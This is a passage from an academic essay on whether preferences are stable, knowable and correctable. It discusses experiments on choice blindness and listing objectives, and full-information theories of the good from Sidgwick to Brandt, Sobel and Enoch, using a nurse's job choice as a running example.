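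The extreme version of Slovic's view, that people construct all their preferences from scratch each time, fits the evidence badly. It doesn't explain why nearly all the students preferred the keyboard to the trackball, or why people describe their attitude to risk in similar terms years apart.

### Constant tastes and changing demand

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took almost the opposite view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed to explain behaviour on the assumption that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". What people ultimately want, in their model, are things such as health or the enjoyment of music, which they produce for themselves from purchases, time and skill:

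U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Z depends on goods bought, time spent and accumulated skill or experience.

The utility function U stays the same. If a person starts buying different things, it is because prices, income, or their ability to turn goods and time into what they want has changed.

Stigler and Becker's best-known case is music. They say that listening builds up a kind of capital, so that each later hour produces more enjoyment. Someone who listens to more and more music can therefore seem to be acquiring a taste for it when their underlying preferences haven't changed.

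A simple version of the model shows how this works. A man divides ten free hours a week between music and walking. An hour of walking always produces one unit of what he wants from walking, and an hour of music produces S units of musical enjoyment, where S is his musical experience. If he spends t hours on music, his utility is

U = √(S × t) + √(10 − t).

The best number of hours works out as t = 10 × S / (1 + S). At first S is 1, and he listens for five hours. After some years S has risen to 4, and he listens for eight. His choice between another hour of music and another hour of walking has reversed, but U has not changed. (The result depends on the form of U. If he added logarithms instead of square roots, he would listen for five hours whatever his experience.)

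This separation of ends from products resembles the move from single preferences to underlying reasons. Ines may start to prefer the hospital because a new bus route gets her home in time for her father's supper, while her reasons stay the same. The model also explains slow changes that come with practice well. It explains preference reversals much less well, because no one gains new skills by switching from choosing a bet to pricing it, and thinking about the last two digits of a social security number does not make a keyboard more useful.

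Stigler and Becker's explanation needs a measure of experience that is independent of the demand that experience is meant to explain. Otherwise, an economist could make any behaviour fit constant tastes by inventing hidden skills. For the music lover, the measure might be the number of hours he has listened or a test of what he can hear in a piece.

### Stable preferences and mistaken answers

People may also have stable preferences but fail to work out what those preferences imply. Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) tested this idea by having people value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box drawn at random. As what Oprea calls a mirror, it paid the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A cautious person might reasonably value the lottery at less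 than $22.50, but nobody has a good reason to value the mirror at anything other than $22.50.

In lotteries, people typically overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse with losses. Economists usually attribute this to attitudes to risk. But Oprea found the same pattern, at about 97% of its strength, when people valued riskless "mirrors" of the lotteries, which pay the lottery's expected value for certain. People who showed the pattern strongly in one also tended to show it strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated things. Asking people to name a single price, instead of giving them a list of prices, changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

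In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment confused people. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly, but their valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual pattern. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a better prospect below a worse one, such as a 90% chance of $25 below a 10% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

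Simonsohn also explains how confusion could mimic attitudes to risk. Someone who picks prices at random between nothing and $25 will average about $12.50, which is far too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50. Careless answers therefore produce the pattern that Oprea found. A person who is careless with the mirrors will probably be careless with the lotteries too, which would create a correlation between their answers to the two.

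Oprea points out in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people went through them. Among those who made no errors, the median valuation of a mirror was correct, but the average still deviated in the usual direction and the correlation with lotteries remained. This is a fair defence of the teaching, but a minority of careless participants could still produce both the deviation and the correlation. Even in the group with no errors, Simonsohn found that 12.4% valued a better prospect below a worse one.

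Newer experiments support the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to more than 4,000 people. Once participants understood which tasks involved no risk, the usual departures from expected utility theory shrank sharply in those tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. People do make mistakes when valuing complicated things, but these mistakes don't explain most of their attitudes to risk.

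### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists who advise governments want to separate mistakes from preferences, so that policies can serve what people really want. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" and criticize it in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Psychologists describe how attention, memory and comparison lead to choices, but nothing in their accounts implies that consistent preferences would remain without the errors.

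Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden discuss a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. They suppose that he has perfect memory, attention and self-control, and point out that he might still feel a stronger desire for whatever is at the front. He has made no factual or logical error, so correcting errors would not give him a stable preference between cake and fruit. The objection that position on a counter is no reason to prefer one food to another depends on a judgement about which differences can justify a preference, and Broome showed that it is hard for a Humean to make such judgements.

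Hausman replies in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. An economist can ask what people would prefer with better information and judgement without supposing that those preferences already exist in their minds. On Hausman's wider view, preferences matter to welfare economics as evidence of what is good for people, and distorted evidence is worth less. This view fits the cold-water case well, because a participant's choice of the longer trial is poor evidence about what is good for him when his memory has left out its length. It fits the cafeteria case less well, since neither the cake choice nor the fruit choice is obviously the distorted one.

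Sugden goes further and defends preferences that people have never thought through. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people can regard their desires as their own even when those desires are inconsistent, and can value the opportunity to act on whatever they turn out to want. Someone who wants cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday may be glad that a cafeteria sells both, and may not want an economist to work out which he really prefers. This is a strong argument about what cafeterias, employers and governments should offer. It helps Ines less, because she already has both offers and wants to know which to accept.

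To defend purification with data, an economist would have to identify a mistake without treating the inconsistency itself as proof of one, then show that people's answers agree once the mistake is removed. The cold-water case comes close to meeting this standard, since almost everyone who sees the two trials side by side chooses the shorter one.

Choices between gambles give weaker evidence of stable preferences. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This violates the independence axiom, because the second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four. Bernheim and colleagues tested whether misunderstanding the options explained this pattern and found that it did not. But the same test missed many clear errors in the tasks without risk, so it may have missed some here too.

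Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden need a different kind of evidence, from people who understand their options and have time to think, but whose answers still depend on how the question is worded. Those people would also have to stand by both answers after seeing them together. If they withdraw one, as people sometimes do in experiments that let them revise inconsistent choices, they have themselves supplied a standard for correcting their choices.

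Ines could try this with the weights for her two jobs. If she realises that she forgot about her evenings when the recruiter asked for a sum in pounds, she has a reason to trust the weights she used when choosing. If she forgot nothing and still finds both sets of weights reasonable, her preferences do not yet determine which job is better.

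## Do people know their own goals and reasons?

Ines may have forgotten about her evenings when the recruiter asked for a sum in pounds. Such lapses are common, and they are a problem for any theory based on stated goals, because it depends on people knowing what they want to achieve. A theory based on underlying reasons depends on people knowing why they prefer one thing to another, which may be harder.

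### What people leave off the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a real decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The table gives the averages.

| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked as relevant | Already written | Recognised only on the list |
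|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Weekend executive MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Unlike the MBA students, who had already chosen their programmes, the internship students were still choosing. They also had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, but they did no better.

Many of the missing objectives were important. In the first study, 71% of students had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had left out the one they ranked first. These figures were 79% and 35% for the executive students, who ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had written and 6.8 to those they had only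 recognised. They gave 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an objective the researchers had added as a check, so they were not just giving everything a high score.

A student who ticks "allows me to meet interesting people" may have remembered an old aim or picked up a new one from the page, and the studies can't separate the two. Bond and colleagues also counted means and ends together. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student who overlooked the first may have missed only a means to the second. On the other hand, students could match one vague answer to several items on the list, and the researchers thought they did this too generously, which would make the omissions look smaller. One half is therefore a rough estimate of how much people leave out.

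Keeney found something similar when he interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, for about an hour each on the aims of its new software company. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them. This is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because the executives may have learned some of those aims from their colleagues.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people list more of their objectives. They asked 295 students to list their objectives for an internship and then try again. The first lists averaged 6.4 objectives. Students asked only to check for omissions added 0.55 on average. Those who first read that people usually list less than half of their objectives, and that the missing ones matter just as much, added 2.8, or 4.9 if the instructions also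 asked for at least nine more. Students rated the additions as highly as their original objectives, though the instructions had more or less told them to expect that.

Giving examples backfired in a separate experiment. Students who saw four sample objectives before listing their own later recognised 10.8 on average that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. A careers adviser who wants to know Ines's goals should therefore challenge her to double her list before suggesting anything.

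Bond and colleagues' explanation for the omissions is less convincing. They argue that people think too narrowly and stay within one or two categories of objective. In the first MBA study, students named an average of 2.60 relevant objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest, whereas a model with no category effect predicted 1.84 and 1.36. But the researchers picked the fullest and emptiest categories after counting, and chance alone makes some categories fuller than others. Suppose a student has 14 relevant objectives, split 3, 3, 4 and 4 among the categories, and has a 44% chance of thinking of each. The fullest category will then contain about 2.5 on average and the emptiest about 0.6, close to the students' results.

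### Asking why a goal matters

A longer list of objectives still mixes ends with means. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney separates them by asking why the person cares about each item. If the answer is another objective, the item is a means. If the item is important in itself, Keeney calls it a fundamental objective, and only fundamental objectives should count when comparing the options. On a pipeline project, for example, following safety procedures matters because it improves the quality of construction, which helps prevent accidents and so save lives.

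Ines's stated goal was pay. Her answers might go like this:

1. Higher pay matters because she could save a deposit sooner.
2. The deposit matters because she wants to buy a flat near her father.
3. Living near him matters because she could spend her evenings with him instead of on a bus.
4. The evenings matter because she wants his company, and she has no further purpose in mind.
5. If pressed, she says that his company is part of a good life.

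Ines should stop at the fourth answer. Keeney's 1992 book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, says that the options must affect a fundamental objective and that the decision must cover the main ways of affecting it. Quality of life fails the second requirement when someone is deciding what to have for dinner, because most of what affects it has nothing to do with dinner. A good life fails it for Ines, because her health and friendships depend on much more than which of two jobs she takes.

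After these questions, she can see that the hospital's higher pay would eventually buy her the evenings that the clinic offers straight away. She may also notice options she had missed, such as asking the hospital for day shifts. She probably wants the higher pay for other reasons too, so she would have to trace those separately.

Keeney's fundamental objectives can include things nobody wants for their own sake, such as low costs in the pipeline decision. An engineer can sensibly stop there, but under Lumer's theory, which admits only intrinsic preferences, the engineer would also have to ask why low costs matter.

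Every answer in Ines's chain is also a claim about why she wants something. If people are bad at explaining their preferences, she could finish the chain with a tidy but wrong account of her own motives.

### Explaining a preference

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) begin *Telling More Than We Can Know* with everyday questions such as "Why did you take that job?" They argue that people answer such questions fluently but have little or no direct access to the mental processes involved. People instead infer what could plausibly have influenced them, much as an observer would. Their answers are right only when the real influence was noticeable and was something people expect to have an effect.

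In a well-known experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' quality. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views, believing they had freely chosen to. The students' attitudes moved towards what they had written. When asked to recall what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. Students in a comparison group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

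Critics have questioned how much follows from this. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper may correctly report that she compared the fabrics and that the last pair felt smoother, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Other psychologists complained early on that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed an experiment on how students judged a job applicant, and found that the students had some insight into what had influenced them.

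The distinction between causes and process supports introspection, but it gives less support to a theory of underlying reasons. Such a theory depends on identifying the feature that explains the preference, and smoothness can't explain a preference between identical stockings. The other criticism is more useful to the theory because it suggests that people's insight varies and that researchers could find out when to trust it.

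Another weakness of the stocking experiment is that it only reveals a pattern across the group. Some shoppers who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen it in any position, and nobody can tell which shoppers gave a wrong explanation.

### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when an individual gives mistaken reasons for a choice. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

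People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no overall difference. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". According to BPS Research Digest, Johansson said that later interviews ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to speak up.

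Most people then explained the choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some of them must be false, because they cited features that only the wrong face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might, for example, say they liked her dark hair. But a few people holding a picture of a solemn face said they had chosen it for the smile, and the face they had really picked was smiling. They still had their original reason and had not noticed that it didn't fit the picture in their hands.

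It was easy to miss a switch between the faces. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* notes that a separate group had judged the women in each pair equally attractive, so most people had little reason to mind which photograph they got. Strong differences make switches easier to notice, though less than one might expect. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports the same trick with jam and tea, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Ines might not notice that the reasons she gives for choosing the clinic have changed since last week, though she would certainly notice if the clinic's contract turned out to be the hospital's.

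People's preferences can also change when they defend an answer they did not give. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) by secretly reversing some of people's answers to a political questionnaire. People corrected only about half of the reversals. When they answered the same questions again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for those answers than among people who had only confirmed them. A larger second experiment had the same result.

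### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote the 1977 article, later tested whether thinking about reasons leads to worse choices. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), he and his colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous poster. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students chose humorous posters more often than the others did, and they were less satisfied with their choice when the researchers telephoned about three weeks later.

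Wilson's explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. Most people can say what is funny about a joke, but few can say why they like a painting. People who have to give reasons list the ones that are easy to say, mistake the list for a full account of their feelings, and choose accordingly. Their old feelings then return, but they still have the poster they chose. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, similarly think that people usually misjudge themselves because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, and less often because they hide unwelcome truths from themselves.

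The poster study was small, and posters are an unusually good case for the theory, since people choose them almost entirely by feeling. Satisfaction may also have dropped partly because people tired of the jokes on the posters. An earlier study by Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found that explaining an attitude changed it mainly in people who knew little about the subject. An experienced nurse choosing between nursing jobs is therefore probably less likely to be misled by explaining her reasons than a student choosing between posters, though her salary is still much easier to put into words than her relationships with patients.

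Keeney's procedure might avoid the problem because it asks what the person wants before considering the options. He calls this principle "values first" in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review). His prompts also help people think of objectives that don't come to mind easily, and Wilson's students seem to have needed that help.

The evidence that this leads to better choices is thin. Bond and colleagues admit that their studies don't directly show that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. They cite Paul Nutt's finding that organisations decide better when they consider more criteria, but those organisations may also be better run. The best evidence comes from medicine, where decision aids describe the treatments and help patients work out what matters to them. Dawn Stacey and colleagues combined 209 trials of these aids in a 2024 review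 for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, and found that patients who used them more often made informed choices that matched their values. But the aids also explain risks and benefits, so the trials can't show how much of the improvement came from thinking about values. Researchers also measured the match against the values patients stated, which may have been wrong.

### Quick reasons and considered ones

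Most of these failures involve reasons that people gave within minutes, about things that hardly mattered to them. They are good grounds for distrusting what Ines tells a friend on her way out of the interview, but weaker grounds for distrusting the reasons she would give after careful reflection, though that depends on what the reflection involves. Extra time is not enough, since the internship students had a week and still left out half of what they later ticked.

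Ines would do better to treat her reasons as guesses and test them. Suppose she says that she prefers the clinic because she would get to know her patients. She can imagine the same clinic with new patients every day. If she would want the job just as much, getting to know them is not her reason. She could be wrong about how much she would want it, so she should also look at her past choices. If she has twice left wards where patients stayed for months, that is evidence against her explanation. She would also learn more from a few trial shifts than from another evening of thinking. This is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's theory, since people who infer their reasons can infer them well or badly.

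She may also find that her explanation was false and keep the reason anyway. Perhaps she liked the clinic because the manager was friendly, and brought up her evenings only when someone asked. Her evenings would then not explain her preference, but they could still be a good reason to choose the clinic if she does care about them.

The political experiment is more troubling for a theory that relies on reflection, because people in it came to hold views they had at first defended only by mistake. If Ines spends a month telling everyone why she wants the clinic, she may come to sincerely endorse reasons she made up on the first day. She can reduce the risk by writing down the case for each job before she leans towards either, then doing it again from scratch some weeks later. If she keeps giving the same few reasons, including on days when she has just been arguing for the hospital, she has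 fairly good evidence that they are hers.

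## Would full information show what a person really wants?

Ines may give the same reasons for weeks and still be wrong about what the jobs are like. People sometimes want a job badly, get it, and are no happier than before. Fehige and Wessels suggest that a defender of preferences can ask whether these people would still have wanted the job if they had fully understood what it involved. Many philosophers and economists hold that the preferences that count are those a person would have if they knew the relevant facts.

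### From Sidgwick to the adviser

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is whatever he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the results of every course open to him. Sidgwick was not satisfied with this definition because it only describes what someone would want under certain conditions. He thought that calling something good also implies that the person rationally ought to seek it.

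John Rawls applied a similar idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People first discard any plan that is plainly a worse way of achieving the same aims. They then imagine carrying out each remaining plan, knowing all the relevant facts, and choose the one that would best fulfil their more fundamental desires. Rawls allowed that someone who deliberates well with incomplete information has chosen rationally even if the plan turns out badly.

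The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they had all the relevant information, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If an exhausted nurse picks the hospital job but would pick the clinic job after resting, her true preference is for the clinic job, even if she already knows everything about both.

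In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier required less than full information. He called a preference "considered" if the person's words and choices agree and the preference is stable under experience and reflection. If Ines says she prefers the hospital but keeps applying to clinics, she has no considered preference. If she has worked in both settings, thought about them, and consistently says and chooses the same thing, her preference is considered even though she doesn't know every fact.

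Peter Railton, in articles from the same year, treated the informed person as an adviser to the actual one. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton's version matters most when the informed and uninformed selves need different things. For example, a walker lost in the hills needs a map, but a fully informed walker would have no use for one. If the lost walker adopted the informed walker's preferences, he would leave the map behind, whereas an informed adviser would tell him to take it.

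Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton were describing a person's good. If the proposal is used as a theory of rational choice, it has to allow for facts the person could not have known. Richard Brandt therefore used two standards, as Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. A desire or action is objectively rational if it reflects all the relevant information available, and subjectively rational if it reflects everything the person's own evidence supports.

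### Brandt's test

Brandt gave the most detailed account of how information is supposed to change what people want. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, stresses that Brandt ruled out induced relaxation and any use of prestige, praise, blame, reward or punishment to influence the person. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change the person's desires, so that the treatment could not introduce other people's values.

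The procedure applies to intrinsic desires and aversions, which Brandt identified as those that persist when a person puts the likely consequences out of mind. A desire is rational if it would survive the procedure and irrational otherwise.

Brandt expected facts to affect even intrinsic desires because he held that people come to want a kind of event more if it has accompanied pleasant events. Hunger and thirst are different because they depend on chemical imbalances in the body, and some things are pleasant because our ancestors would not have survived without enjoying them. But learned associations can be misleading. In her book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper describes an adult who craves condensed milk and neglects friendship because as an infant he associated the milk with being cared for. The association should weaken if he repeatedly notices that milk and care are different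 things. Brandt required repetition because a single reminder would probably do little.

The abstract of Brandt's 1998 paper *The Rational Criticism of Preferences*, in the volume edited by Fehige and Wessels, lists seven ways a preference can be defective. The examples here are invented.

| Source of the preference | Example |
|---|---|
| Inadequate representation of the facts | A couple want a house by the sea but have never pictured it in winter |
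| A temporary motivational state | A hungry shopper wants enough food for a month |
| Generalising from an abnormal case | A man bitten by a sick dog dislikes all dogs |
| Overlooking unpleasant facts about the object | A student wants to be a surgeon and never thinks of the nights on call |
| Failing to discriminate | A listener who can't tell one kind of opera from another avoids them all |
| Suggestions by teachers | A pupil looks down on manual work because a teacher did |
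| False or unjustified beliefs | A woman dislikes a neighbour who she wrongly thinks robbed her |

A preference with such a history is not automatically irrational. Brandt proposed counting a preference as rationally criticised only if reflecting on the defect changes it.

Suppose again that Ines hates supervising other people and gives it a value of −10. The aversion is intrinsic, because it remains when she puts longer hours and other consequences out of her mind. She then remembers that it came from running a ward one winter when half the staff were ill and her manager shouted at her, so she has generalised from an abnormal experience.

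She finds out how many nurses she would supervise at the hospital and what its supervisors do in an ordinary week. Over the next month, whenever the thought of supervising makes her uneasy, she pictures such a week in detail and notes how it differs from that winter. If the aversion shrinks to −2 and stays there, most of it was irrational on Brandt's test. Promotion is worth 50 to her apart from the supervising, so its total value rises from 40 to 48. The hospital's expected utility rises from 32 to 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 20 = 36.8. The clinic, at 55, is still better, but if the two jobs had been closer in expected utility, the correction could have changed which one she should choose.

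### Desires that fail too easily or not at all

Brandt saw that almost everything people have learned to like might fail his test, because anyone can find some difference between a thing and the occasion on which they first enjoyed it. In a passage that Piper quotes, he worries that a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness might turn out to be irrational. He responded by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it.

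Piper objects that this is no real restriction, because what "would actually" happen is still only hypothetical. That doesn't seem to follow. We can imagine a steel cup shattering when someone drops it, but it wouldn't actually shatter, and this is a fact about the cup. There may also be a fact about whether a month of reflection would weaken Ines's love of carols. But this fact depends on how deeply she learned to love them, which has little to do with whether they are worth listening to.

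The same feature protects desires that most people would criticise. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if it was learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish it. Sennett applies this to a man who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If picturing the facts vividly has no effect on his craving, the craving is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt could say that the man has not fully taken in the facts, but Sennett calls this speculation unless there is independent evidence for it.

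Sennett suggests three categories instead of two. Desires that the procedure weakens would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it leaves unchanged would be non-rational. This avoids calling the drinker's craving rational, but it doesn't settle how a theory of choice should treat the craving. Many ordinary likings would probably also count as non-rational.

Like followers of Hume, Brandt held that beliefs never motivate people without desires. Another of Piper's cases raises a difficulty for this view. A 20-year-old knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 is too far away to worry her. If the facts extinguish her desire to start smoking, they have changed what she does without serving any desire she now has. Piper thinks Brandt's procedure requires an exception to this view in such cases, but Brandt could reply that facts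 can remove a motive without supplying a new one.

### When a fact changes a desire without giving a reason

A problem with any test of this kind is that vivid facts can change people by shocking, disgusting or tiring them. Anna Kusser's published reply to Brandt's 1998 paper has an apt name for this problem as its title, "Rational by Shock". Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), imagines that a vivid awareness of what happens in other people's digestive systems might put him off eating in company, even though he would have learned nothing that counts against dinner with friends.

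Fatigue could do the same to Ines. Her evenings with her father account for 35 of the clinic's 55. Suppose she follows Brandt's procedure and pictures those evenings repeatedly and accurately. After a month, she is so bored by the exercise that she values the evenings at only 15. The clinic's total falls to 35. If she doesn't mind supervising, the hospital's total is 38, which makes it the better choice. Every fact she considered was true and relevant, but the repetition alone may have changed her preference.

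A more extreme example comes from Richard Chappell's post *desires based on false beliefs* (2010). Someone has a brain implant that will make him want to eat grass if he learns new facts about plant biology. His present diet depends on his ignorance, but only because learning these facts would change his tastes. This gives him no reason to start eating grass now. Chappell argues that a theorist who bases reasons on desires should treat some realistic cases in the same way. A man might unconditionally want to harm Joe, yet lose this desire if he learned more about him. If the desire never rested on any belief about Joe, Chappell thinks losing it would have no more rational significance than gaining the taste for grass.

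Sennett argues that Brandt's evidence that information can alter desires does not show that information corrects them, since drugs and conditioning alter desires too. Drugs can also alter beliefs, but we can explain how this differs from learning: drugs disrupt the way people normally form beliefs. Brandt would need a similar explanation of why repeated vivid reflection is the normal way to correct a desire and not another kind of disruption. Sennett also asks why Brandt kept vividness and repetition but excluded relaxation, since nobody has to repeat a fact for weeks to believe it properly.

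An obvious repair is to count only changes that occur because a fact gives the person a reason. If Ines learned that her father would rather spend his evenings alone, that would count against the clinic in a way her boredom with the exercise does not. But Brandt wanted a test free of value judgements, and this repair requires a judgement about which facts are reasons. Fehige and Wessels describe the objection that it is incoherent to reduce reason and value to preference if preferences must meet normative standards before they can make a choice wise. A defender can avoid that charge by using the person's own standards. Her father's wish to be alone matters to Ines because she cares whether he enjoys her company.

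### Knowing many lives at once

Ines has to compare only two jobs, but accounts of a person's good often require comparing all the lives open to that person. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this may be impossible. Descriptions are not always enough, because people may not understand what a life is like until they have lived it, and living one life can prevent someone from experiencing another. Sobel's example is an Amish person whose way of life includes not knowing about the alternatives. Someone who remembers those alternatives can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

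A defender might suppose that the informed person lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. Sobel doubts that this helps, because nobody knows how a mind would react to recovering from so many amnesias. The reaction might again be a shock that reveals nothing about the lives. Fehige and Wessels raise a similar doubt about preferences between whole possible worlds, most of which may be too large for anyone to picture.

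Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the problem concerns character as well as memory. To appreciate a life from the inside, a person needs the traits and concerns of someone who lives it. For example, a person needs faith to be consoled by prayer, but must lack it to feel an unbeliever's pride in facing death without consolation. Anyone who somehow combined all such traits would be so unlike Ines that she could reasonably ask why their preferences should have any authority over hers.

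Railton's version has the same problem, because his adviser must also be fully informed. Sobel adds that an adviser who had experienced far richer lives might regard Ines's life much as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and might even think her better off dead. Railton can require the adviser to consider what Ines should want as she actually is. But if the adviser's reactions are the only standard, we have no independent way to tell sympathetic advice from contemptuous advice.

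The order in which someone learns the facts may matter too. A nurse who tries the emergency department first may then find a quiet clinic dull, but if she had started at the clinic, she might have found the emergency department unbearable. If she would end up preferring a different job depending on the order, full information supports two answers about what she really wants. Ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 orders. J. David Velleman pointed out in a 1988 article on Brandt that the medium can also matter, because words and pictures of the same fact may move people differently.

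One could count only the preferences that stay the same whatever the order or medium in which the information is presented. Those plausibly reflect more than the presentation. But there might be few of them, and the person would have no informed preference about the remaining choices.

A more modest reply is that ordinary choices don't require knowledge of every life. Ines can visit both workplaces and talk to people who left them. Gauthier's considered preferences require only this sort of experience, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections hardly affect them. But partial information can make a preference worse. Someone who learns exactly how pleasant a drug is but nothing about withdrawal is better informed than before, but also more likely to make a mistake. Anyone who requires less than full information therefore has to say which facts are enough.

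### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies giving more weight to the desires a person would have if fully informed than to the person's actual desires. We trust a working clock more than a broken one because it tracks the time, which does not depend on either clock. If some things were worth wanting whether or not anyone wanted them, we could trust informed desires for the same reason, since informed people would be better at detecting those things. But many defenders of informed preferences think that desires make things valuable, which leaves no independent value to detect. They may then have no better reason for appealing to informed desires than to avoid embarrassing examples, and Enoch considers that reason ad hoc.

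Sobel replies, in his 2009 article on subjectivism and idealisation, that information gives people desires about the right object. Suppose Ines wants the hospital post because she imagines long conversations with patients, but the actual post consists mostly of paperwork. She favours an imaginary job. Her attitudes can give value to the actual post only if they are attitudes to the post as it is. This requirement doesn't assume that the post has an independent value for her to detect.

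Fehige and Wessels similarly connect preference with understanding. Someone who reacts positively to the sentence "I shall drive a Rolls Royce" wishes to drive one only if they understand what the sentence means. Having the desire therefore requires some information. This answers Enoch where the facts describe the thing wanted, but it doesn't justify everything that Harsanyi and Brandt require. Ines can understand the hospital post without being in the best possible state of mind or picturing it every day for a month.

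Other theorists do without idealised desires. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), complains that philosophers bring them in to solve whatever problem comes up. One such problem is that a thirsty person may want to drink from a river without knowing it is polluted. Heathwood says satisfying the thirst is good in itself for this person, but drinking is bad all things considered, because the resulting illness frustrates many other desires. If quenching the thirst is worth 5 and the illness subtracts 40, drinking leaves the person 35 worse off. The calculation uses only desires the person actually has at some time.

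Heathwood's subject is welfare, but a theory of rational choice can take the same approach. It can use correct probabilities, or those the evidence supports, and leave intrinsic desires unchanged. This deals with the cases of the polluted river and the man who mistakes petrol for gin. Facts are still useful, even for intrinsic desires. If Ines wants specialised work for its own sake but has never done it, she may stop wanting it once she has it, and information can help her predict this. On Heathwood's approach, though, her informed desire matters only as evidence of what she will want.

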